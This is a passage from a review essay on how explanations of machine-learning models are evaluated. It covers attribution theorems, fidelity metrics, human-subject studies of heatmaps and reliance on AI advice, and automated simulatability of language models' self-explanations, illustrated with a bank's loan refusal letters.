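The theorem has two main assumptions. Some of the reference inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with suitable straight-line pieces elsewhere, because the proof uses these distant pieces to produce the required attribution. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

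A worst-case guarantee might matter little if the methods did better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on ten networks trained on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. This is compatible with SHAP's near-perfect results on models with known contributions. Those tests concerned each feature's share of the output relative to a reference, whereas the applicant is asking about the effect of a small change.

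Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether small changes in a feature ever move the output by at least $\varepsilon$, a tester can try $n$ random changes of up to $\delta$. If the output never changes faster than $L$ times the feature, the chance of detecting a real effect is

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

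and the test never reports an effect that isn't there. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five queries detect an effect 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and for ten features it takes roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same when developers retrain it, and put every feature in order. In their example, a credit model's main factor is income after about half of the training runs and the debt-to-income ratio after the other half. This is troubling for a lender, but it doesn't make either explanation wrong, because the two models may really use different features. A refusal notice has to describe the model that made the decision.

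### How far do better tests help?

Defenders of computation can reply that many of these faults come from badly chosen tests. Using models with known answers removes the need to guess the truth, and designers can include inputs with missing parts in the training data. A bank can count how often a rule holds among real applicants, without inventing strange inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

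Testing fidelity measures against known explanations still requires a definition of a correct explanation. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four measures on decision trees, whose workings anyone can read. They derived what they regarded as perfect explanations from the trees, but none of the measures gave these explanations perfect scores, and even the best was 30% off. They concluded that current measures are too unreliable for real use.

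But their perfect explanations gave each pixel on the path through the tree a number based on how the tree had sorted its training data. That number doesn't necessarily equal the change in output when the pixel changes. The loan model's $x_2x_3$ is itself a small decision tree, and no pair of numbers can predict every change in its output. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from treating a tree's path as a list of contributions.

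Measuring agreement on real applicants has a different weakness because, as in the bail study, a rule can match the model on every applicant and still name the wrong feature. To expose the error, a tester has to create cases that never occur and then choose replacement values for them.

A bank could avoid much of the ambiguity by stating the claim in full: "If your credit use had been below 30% and nothing else had changed, we would have approved you." One query to the model would show whether that is true. Most notices just list reasons, and no computation on the model can show what applicants take the list to mean.

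## Do explanations with high fidelity scores help people?

An accurate refusal notice can still confuse an applicant, and its fidelity score would not show this. Many researchers therefore argue that such scores can replace tests on people only if experiments have shown that people do better with explanations that score higher. There have been few such experiments. Most found little or no connection between an explanation's score and how well people did, but some of those did not measure fidelity, and the one that controlled fidelity directly found that it mattered.

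### Explanation as communication

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, in *Explainable AI*, start from a remark by the psychologist Denis Hilton: "Someone explains something to someone." A fidelity score compares the explanation with the model and leaves out the person who receives it. That person usually wants to know why one thing happened rather than another, often without stating the alternative. If someone asks why Mr Jones opened the window, "because he was hot" doesn't help if they want to know why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. Similarly, "high debts" may be an accurate reason for refusing a loan but not explain to the applicant why the bank approved a neighbour with the same debts.

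Miller and colleagues feared that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves, much as programmers often design software that suits other programmers. They looked at 17 papers on explainable AI from a workshop's reading list and found that only four used data on human behaviour to evaluate their methods. But they did not want every paper to include an experiment on people, and they accepted computed proxies as valid, especially for methods in early development.

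Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend computed proxies mainly for kinds of explanation that experiments on people have already validated, but they leave open which proxies suit which tasks. To find out, they propose a large table in which each row is a real task, such as identifying patients with pneumonia, each column is a type of explanation, and each cell records how well people did the task with that explanation. Patterns in the table could show which qualities of explanations matter for which tasks. The table would be expensive to fill because even one cell takes an experiment with real users.

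*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) compares untested explainers to drugs sold without clinical trials. The comparison works for explainers meant to help someone do a task, but less well for refusal notices, because the law requires accurate reasons whether or not they help the applicant.

Suh and colleagues also respond to the objection that human subjects are biased. They point out that standard test datasets contain human biases too, and researchers use them anyway. This doesn't fully answer Herman's worry about human bias, which researchers can better address by giving people tasks with right and wrong answers.

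### How often do researchers test on people?

Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research publications. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers reviewed these and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested an explainer on people.

The true share is probably much higher. The search picked up an abstract only if a word like "human" or "user" came just before a word like "test", "evaluation" or "feedback". "Study" was not on the list, so the search missed papers whose abstracts mentioned only a "user study". It also missed papers that described their experiments only in the main text. Some of the 18,254 papers use explanations for scientific discovery and don't need to test them on a wider audience, although Suh and colleagues think these are a small minority. They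 say that even if their search had missed nine out of ten tests, the share would still be only 7%.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, read the main text of 312 papers that introduced an explainer at one of twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. About one in five included a user study, nearly 30 times the rate that Suh and colleagues reported. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. Their figure for user studies is more reliable than Suh and colleagues' for new explainers at leading conferences, but it doesn't cover journals or papers published after 2020.

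Researchers have practical reasons to avoid user studies. Nauta and colleagues note that small changes to an explainer's settings can produce thousands of explanations, too many to test on people. They also cite a warning from software design research that user testing done too early can stifle creative ideas or promote poor ones.

### Learning to predict a classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people learn how an image classifier behaves. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps, then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images. Each person did this three times.

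Participants did not see heatmaps during the tests, because a heatmap can reveal the classifier's answer. If an explainer coloured every picture red when the classifier answered "wolf", people could predict the answers perfectly without knowing anything about how the classifier reached them. Without heatmaps, participants could use only what they had learned from the earlier images.

Colin and colleagues measured the benefit of an explainer by comparing people who had trained with its heatmaps to people who had trained without any:

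$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\Pr\bigl[\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr]}{\Pr\bigl[\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr]}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for a new image $x$, and $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ images with heatmaps. $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied the same images without heatmaps. A value above 1 means the heatmaps helped. After the first five images in one task, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 77.6% of the classifier's answers correctly, compared with 55.7% for people who had not, so Utility-5 was 77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39. The overall Utility score is the area under the curve of these values across the three tests, which is roughly their average.

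The experiment had three tasks. In the first, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two families of plants by leaves that laypeople find hard to tell apart. The third used photographs of red foxes and kit foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, because the classifier often confused the two. In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong about half of the images, so people couldn't do well just by recognising the animal.

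Bold figures in the table mark results that were significantly better than those without heatmaps. The control heatmaps highlighted visually striking parts of each picture without using the classifier.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
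| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps helped people most when the classifier had a simple bias, helped a little with the leaves, and did not help with the foxes. No explainer was best in all three cases. Colin and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's broad patches of colour suited a classifier that relied on the background, while the plain gradient's fine detail suited one that relied on leaf veins and edges.

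Colin and colleagues then compared Utility with fidelity. They measured fidelity mainly with a deletion test, and repeated the comparison with an insertion test and μFidelity. None of these measures predicted which explainers would help. In the husky and leaf tasks, the least useful explainers included some with the highest deletion scores. They conclude that focusing too heavily on fidelity seems to make explanations less useful.

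The data don't fully support that conclusion. With six explainers, a correlation within one task must be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The explainers' heatmaps also looked different, so fidelity was only one possible reason for their different results. Wang and Wang's experiment suggests that deletion tests may also favour heatmaps that mark scattered pixels. If people find such heatmaps hard to read, higher fidelity scores would go with lower usefulness even if actual fidelity did no harm.

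Colin and colleagues offer another explanation for why heatmaps didn't help people in the fox task. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. It may highlight an ear without showing whether the classifier responded to the ear's length, colour or point. They therefore measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and in the fox task the similarity was high for every explainer. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the regions highlighted by integrated gradients in the leaf task were about as similar as any in the fox task, and those heatmaps still helped people.

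They also estimated each heatmap's complexity from how much a computer could compress the image. The least complex heatmaps were the most useful in the husky task, but the pattern was inconclusive for the leaves.

### Heatmaps or similar pictures?

People who use a classifier often care more about whether its latest answer is right than about how it works. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge this. Everyone saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence. Some people also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Others saw a heatmap of the most eye-catching object, made without using the classifier. The last group saw nearest examples, the three training photographs with the same label that the classifier represented most similarly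 to the one being judged.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did best with nearest examples, and the differences between the three kinds of heatmap could have been due to chance. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with either nearest examples or extremal perturbation than with the confidence figure alone.

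The harm in the dog-breed task depends partly on which images the researchers chose. A third were ordinary photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, a third were ordinary photographs it had labelled wrongly, and a third were photographs the researchers had subtly altered to fool it. A person who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group in that task. Any explanation that made people more willing to accept labels would therefore tend to lower their scores.

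Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how well people would do on unaltered dog photographs if easy and hard cases were as common as they are in practice. In this estimate, people shown nearest examples did best, at 82.9%. Accepting or rejecting labels by a fixed confidence cut-off, with no person involved, scored 81.1%. People who saw only the confidence figure or a heatmap did worse than the cut-off.

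Nearest examples can help people without revealing much about how the classifier works. In one case, the classifier labeled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the three nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. A user could learn from these examples what lorikeets look like and reject the label. Eleven machine learning experts took the same test on ImageNet, and the six who saw nearest examples were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM. These groups are too small to prove much, but the result agrees with the larger experiment.

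Nguyen and colleagues found little correlation between people's accuracy with heatmaps and three common automatic scores. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero. The scores compared each heatmap with a box that a person had drawn around the object in the picture. Like a comparison with doctors' outlines of tumours, this measures whether a heatmap matches human expectations, which is closer to plausibility than to fidelity. The result therefore shows that plausible heatmaps are not necessarily useful, but it is not evidence against fidelity scores.

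### Recent comparisons of scores and people

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared computed scores, people's ratings and people's performance in one experiment. The 166 participants, who had degrees in information or communication technology, saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation and did tasks such as estimating the classifier's accuracy. Their trust and satisfaction were about the same for all three methods. They performed best with Grad-CAM, although guided backpropagation had the best computed scores.

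Guided backpropagation also had mixed results in the tests with random weights, so its high scores are a reason to doubt the measures. Some of the measures were of properties other than fidelity, such as how concise the heatmap was. Kares and colleagues found links between some scores and people's understanding, but many were in an unexpected direction.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that computed scores for counterfactual explanations agreed only weakly with people's judgements of how good the explanations were, and that combining several scores didn't reliably help. Someone who accepts Herman's argument wouldn't see this as a problem, because if people tend to like misleading explanations, a good score should sometimes disagree with them.

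### What happens when only fidelity changes?

All of these studies compared explanations that differed in several ways. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, changed only fidelity. They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B. There was no real AI. The researchers had added a peak to every class A line and a valley to every class B line, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap on the line showed where to look, but not whether the feature there was a peak or a valley.

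For one group, the heatmap covered the whole feature. For the others, the researchers moved it sideways so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature and some of the irrelevant line beside it. Participants practised on 20 lines and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted its answers for 20 more lines with heatmaps but no feedback.

| Overlap with the true feature | Average accuracy | People who could name the rule |
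|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. The groups with 70% and 55% overlap did significantly worse than the group with accurate heatmaps, while the drop from 100% to 85% could be due to chance. This result is the best evidence that fidelity helps people understand a model, because the heatmaps otherwise looked alike and people had little other information to use. Baer and colleagues also describe three earlier experiments in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate at tasks such as identifying birds. But people in those experiments worked with an AI, so they may have done worse because they trusted it too much or too little.

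The data don't establish the threshold that Baer and colleagues suggest, a level of overlap between 70% and 100% below which further errors make no difference. People shown heatmaps with 70% overlap were already only about four points above guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the worse heatmaps misled people or just failed to help them.

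Accurate heatmaps were not enough for everyone. In the group with 100% overlap, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of the answers right, while many others were close to guessing. A rough calculation shows how an average can hide this split. Suppose a share $s$ of people learn the rule and always predict correctly, while the rest guess. Average accuracy is then

$$s + 0.5(1 - s) = 0.5 + 0.5s$$

An average of 69.0% would mean that 38% of people had learned the rule. The same calculation gives 25% for the group with 85% overlap, 9% for the group with 70% and 5% for the group with 55%. Real participants don't divide so neatly, and the random peaks made some lines ambiguous even for someone who knew the rule. Still, the results fit the idea that lower fidelity mainly reduces the number of people who work out the rule.

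### Unnecessary, insufficient or badly measured?

An explanation can help people in some ways without being faithful to the model. Nearest examples helped people notice a classifier's mistakes by telling them more about the things it was labelling, much as a good textbook might help a doctor catch a wrong diagnosis. But when people need to know how the model decides and can't find out any other way, as in Baer's experiment, an unfaithful explanation leaves them close to guessing.

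An explanation needs high fidelity to help people, but fidelity is not enough, because people also have to work out what the explanation means. Over half of the people with perfect heatmaps failed to reach 80% accuracy on a rule as simple as "peak or valley". Many real models follow far more complicated rules, so people probably have more trouble understanding even accurate explanations of them.

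The main evidence that common fidelity scores measure fidelity badly is that they conflict with one another. They also failed to predict usefulness in the experiments by Colin and by Kares, but this is weaker evidence, because even a perfect score would predict usefulness badly if people struggled to read the most faithful heatmaps. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need a model whose workings are known, and explanations whose fidelity and format vary independently. They could then check whether each score tracks the known fidelity and whether people do better as that fidelity rises.

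Such an experiment should also include models that are wrong. Baer's simulated AI always gave the correct class, so a heatmap that was faithful to the AI also described the lines accurately. If a cancer detector relies on time stamps, a faithful heatmap would highlight the stamp. Users might then realise that the detector is unreliable, or dismiss the heatmap as a mistake.

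## Which human tests measure understanding and which measure liking?

A bank could test its refusal letters by asking people whether the letters are convincing. It could also ask them to predict the model's next decision, or to say when the model has made a mistake. Herman's warning about persuasion applies mainly to opinions, but a misleading explanation can also do well on tasks with right answers. The table starts with the tests most exposed to persuasion.

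| What people do | How an explanation could score well without describing the model |
|---|---|
| Vote for an explanation or rate their trust | It looks sensible |
| Predict the model's output with the explanation in view | It contains the output |
| Predict the output with the explanation hidden | It names a feature that usually accompanies the real one |
| Judge whether the model is right | It makes people accept more outputs, and most outputs are right |
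| Do the real task | It makes people follow a good model more often, or teaches them about the subject |

The order is only rough, because judging outputs and doing the real task can both reward persuasion when the model is nearly always right.

### Votes and ratings

Hase and Bansal checked whether people's ratings of explanations matched how well the explanations helped them predict a model's output. They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did", and predicted the model's output for an edited version of the same input.

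Ratings were a poor guide to who would predict correctly. Hase and Bansal estimate, with 95% confidence, that a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. They point out that this doesn't prove there is no link. Their data can't rule out a gain of five points for every step on the scale, which would be a large effect. On the income data, LIME got the highest average rating (5.36) and also helped students most, but a combination of four explainers got the second-highest rating (5.10) and improved their predictions by only 0.3 points.

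Baer and colleagues found a similar gap in their experiment with shifted heatmaps. Their participants also rated the heatmaps on five questions, such as whether they seemed complete. The ratings correlated with each other at 0.65 to 0.83, but none correlated with accuracy above 0.24. They also fell more slowly than accuracy did as the heatmaps got worse. Participants seem to have formed one general impression of the heatmaps and repeated it in every answer.

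Even professional data scientists can feel confident that they understand an explanation while missing faults in the model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model with six planted problems. The participants had charts from either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. They found about 2.5 of the problems on average, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, and the chart accurately showed predicted income jumping at that age. One participant noticed the jump and admitted not knowing the reason, but decided that it "makes sense" and approved the faulty model.

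Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged to make the least important features look the most important. This group rated the explanations as no less reasonable than the others did. But it was less confident that the *model* was reasonable, so people had noticed something odd that their ratings of the explanations didn't reflect. About two thirds of all respondents still rated the model favourably for deployment.

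### Predicting the model

Colin and colleagues hid their heatmaps during the tests because an explanation can reveal the model's answer. LIME's explanations, for instance, include an estimate of the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases the explanations described.

To prevent this, Hase and Bansal had students study 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predict its outputs for new cases. The students then studied the same 16 cases again with explanations, and repeated the predictions without the explanations. Hase and Bansal made sure the model was wrong on half of the cases, so that students couldn't succeed just by knowing the right answer. They credit any improvement to the explanations, though reading the examples a second time could also have helped.

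Most of the explanations made little difference, and only two results were statistically significant. LIME raised people's accuracy on the income model by about 11 points, from an average of 71%, across both kinds of simulation test. An explainer that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, from 63%. These two gains are weak evidence, because there were only about four tests for each combination of explainer and dataset, and one comparison in 20 would reach significance by chance.

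An explanation can be true of one case without helping people predict what the model will do in another. The film model gave a positive label to the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". Anchor's rule for this review was that the word "bittersweet" leads to a positive label. In the edited review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied and students had to guess whether the label would change. Across all the explainers, only 7 of 13 answers about this review were right.

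Hiding the explanation turns the task partly into a memory test. Some of the students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reduces this problem by alternating study and testing. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a before-and-after design like Hase and Bansal's to test language models' explanations of their own behavior.

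Researchers also need to separate predicting the model's answer from knowing the right one. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, counts how often people choose the classifier's label and how often they choose the true one. Someone who knows birds well may name the species correctly but fail to predict the classifier's mistake.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

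Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 people each on explanations of image classifiers. In some studies, people saw one explanation at a time and said whether they thought the classifier was right. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the right labels and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With three classifiers designed to be interpretable, they accepted between 54% and 63% of the wrong labels.

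Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions, but their studies had no comparison group without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge by, because the studies hid the birds' names to keep people from relying on their own knowledge. People may accept most of what a classifier tells them, whether or not they see a heatmap.

In a harder test, people saw four heatmaps of the same bird, each supporting a different label, and chose the one for the correct label. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is close to chance. When asked instead which label the classifier had chosen in those wrong cases, they answered correctly 53.6% of the time. People who can predict a model's output may therefore still miss its errors.

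*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE did not represent some of the models accurately because it hid the numbers they use to compare images. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations after pilot studies showed that the full versions overwhelmed people. One model used a decision tree with 511 decision points, and participants worked through only the last two. Bad results for the simplified explanations may not apply to the full ones, but most people couldn't have used the full ones.

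In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) included people who got the AI's answers without explanations. The researchers noticed that earlier experiments had reported benefits from explanations only where the AI was more accurate than the people using it. In one of these experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87.0% of the time. Anything that makes people follow such an AI more often will probably improve their results.

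A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly in a share $a$ of cases. People accept a share $r$ of its right answers and a share $w$ of its wrong ones, and give the opposite answer when they reject one. Their accuracy is

$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

If a persuasive explanation raises both $r$ and $w$ by an amount $d$, accuracy changes by

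$$a\,d - (1-a)\,d = (2a-1)\,d$$

When an AI is right 87% of the time, persuading people to accept its answers 10 percentage points more often raises their accuracy by 7.4 points, even though they have become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the AI is right half the time, the same increase in acceptance leaves accuracy unchanged. In Nguyen's dog-breed test, where only a third of the labels were right, it would lower accuracy by 3.3 points.

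Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions from a law school admission test. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words LIME highlighted reached 88%. Explanations also added no significant benefit over the AI's answer and confidence on book reviews and logic questions.

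The averages barely moved because explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could recognise those mistakes without help.

Two details of the experiment support Herman's concern about selection. Bansal and colleagues chose this combination of classifier and LIME because human judges ranked it highest among the systems tried. The researchers also tested highlights chosen by a person. On beer reviews, 53% of participants found these useful, compared with 38% for the AI's highlights, but the person's highlights did not make participants significantly more accurate.

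In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 308 people found the same pattern for language models. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to difficult questions. Links to sources, which gave people something to check the answers against, also increased reliance on right answers, though less strongly, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

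A test can be unfair to participants if it counts a failure every time they accept a wrong answer from the AI. In a 2023 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman describes a person who correctly judges that an AI is more likely to be right and follows it, but the AI is wrong that time. Many researchers would call this over-reliance, although the decision was sensible. To show that an explanation caused a mistake, they need to compare many decisions made with and without the explanation.

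### From predictions to decisions

The experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed some people the whole model, so the explanation could not be unfaithful. The model predicted New York apartment prices by adding an amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices. The researchers varied only whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people could see the formula.

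In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they didn't follow the model any more closely when it was right to do so. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model badly overpriced it. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

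A third experiment asked people for their own estimates before they saw the model, and then measured how far they moved towards it:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight measures influence, so a persuasive explanation could raise it without helping anyone. In this case, the simple formula had no more influence than a hidden eight-feature model, and people who saw a formula were no longer worse at correcting the overpriced apartment.

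Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. In a fourth experiment, the harm returned, but a warning that the apartment was unusual removed it. So showing people a model doesn't have to make them careless, and simple remedies seem to work. Still, a researcher who tested only how well people predicted the model's output would have recommended the two-feature formula and missed the problem.

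*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with a real decision. Participants saw photographs of meals and explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The explanations either showed four meals the AI considered similar or listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the simplified task, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 other people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with both the AI's advice and its explanations.

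| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Accuracy of real decisions, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of real decisions, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people making real decisions | 37% | 63% |

People making real decisions preferred the kind of explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The simplified task did not reveal this problem, since people predicted the AI equally well with either kind. The task was only partly misleading, because overall accuracy on the real task also did not differ significantly between the two kinds. Explanations helped overall, as people were right 74% of the time with them, 68% with the AI's advice alone and 46% with no AI.

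Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ in how much attention people pay. Someone who has to predict the AI's decision must study the explanation, but someone judging a meal can skip it and take the AI's advice. When they asked 11 people to think aloud while making real decisions, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the simplified task. Thinking aloud had probably made them more attentive than ordinary users.

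### Designing a harder test

A good experiment starts by stating what the explanation is for. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, criticise studies that ask people which explanation is "better" without doing this. People who rely on an AI's advice, for example, need to know when the model is unsure. Simulation tests don't measure whether people can tell this from the explanation, and Liao and colleagues suggest testing it directly.

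If the bank wants its letters to help refused applicants find mistakes in their credit files, it should test the letters on people who have recently applied for loans, because other groups may read them differently. Experience matters even within one profession. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 data scientists, found that the novices used interpretability tools out of curiosity, while the experts cared more about efficiency and were more cautious.

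One group of participants would get the real letter, another a letter without reasons, and a third a letter in the same style with reasons taken from another applicant's refusal. If the borrowed reasons helped as much as the real ones, the benefit would come from the look of the letter or the encouragement to check the file, as with placebo explanations. Half the files should contain a mistake that led the model to the wrong decision. The bank would count the mistakes people found and the correct entries they questioned, since a letter that only made people suspicious would raise both counts.

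If the real letter didn't help, the bank would need to know whether the letter lacked useful information or people failed to use it. To separate these possibilities, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, calculate the best result anyone could achieve with the explanation and how far that exceeds what people achieve without it. They then measure how much the explanation changes people's decisions. If an ideal reader could find 90% of the mistakes with the letter but applicants find 50%, the bank should rewrite the letter. If even an ideal reader gained nothing from the letter, any change in what applicants do would have to come from something other than information.

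A misleading letter could still pass if the planted mistakes all concerned debts and missed payments. It would do well by naming those factors correctly, even if it left out the model's use of the applicant's postcode. Applicants might also conclude from a helpful letter that the model was fair, though the experiment never tested whether it was.

Asking people to predict the model's decisions might not reveal the omission. As in the bail study, people could predict nearly every decision correctly, even with the letter hidden, by using a feature that usually accompanies the one the model uses, such as income. Researchers would think to test invented applicants with high incomes and poor postcodes only if they already suspected that the postcode mattered.

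## Can a model take the place of the human subject?

Testing explanations on people is slow, and a bank with twenty versions of a refusal letter could hardly afford a study of each. A computed fidelity score is cheap but doesn't take the reader into account. As a compromise, some researchers use automated simulatability, in which a program takes the person's place in a simulation test and predicts what the explained model will do. The program is usually another language model, since it can read an explanation written in ordinary sentences.

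### How to calculate the gain

Suppose a language model refuses a loan application and gives high debts as the reason. Researchers collect similar applications and record the model's decision on each. They then show a second model, the predictor, the original application, the decision on it and one of the similar applications, and ask what the first model decided there. The predictor guesses once without the written reason and once with it. The simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy:

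$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

If the predictor gets 70 of 100 applications right without the reason and 79 with it, the gain is 9 percentage points. A predictor that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points, so researchers may also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

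In the example, the normalised gain is 9 / 30, or 30%. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 93% would also give 30%. Zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it made the predictions worse. The normalised gain becomes unreliable when the predictor already does well. At a starting accuracy of 95%, a chance difference of one percentage point changes it by 20 percentage points.

### The gains from self-explanations

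Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) introduced the normalised gain in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and applied it to the self-explanations of 18 language models. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and explained each answer. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. In most datasets, the two cases were real records that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Mayne and colleagues expected hint-based tests to stop working as models improved, although Dhoot and colleagues later got all eleven of their models to follow simple hints.

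Five language models acted as predictors. The table gives their average accuracy for some of the 18 models.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
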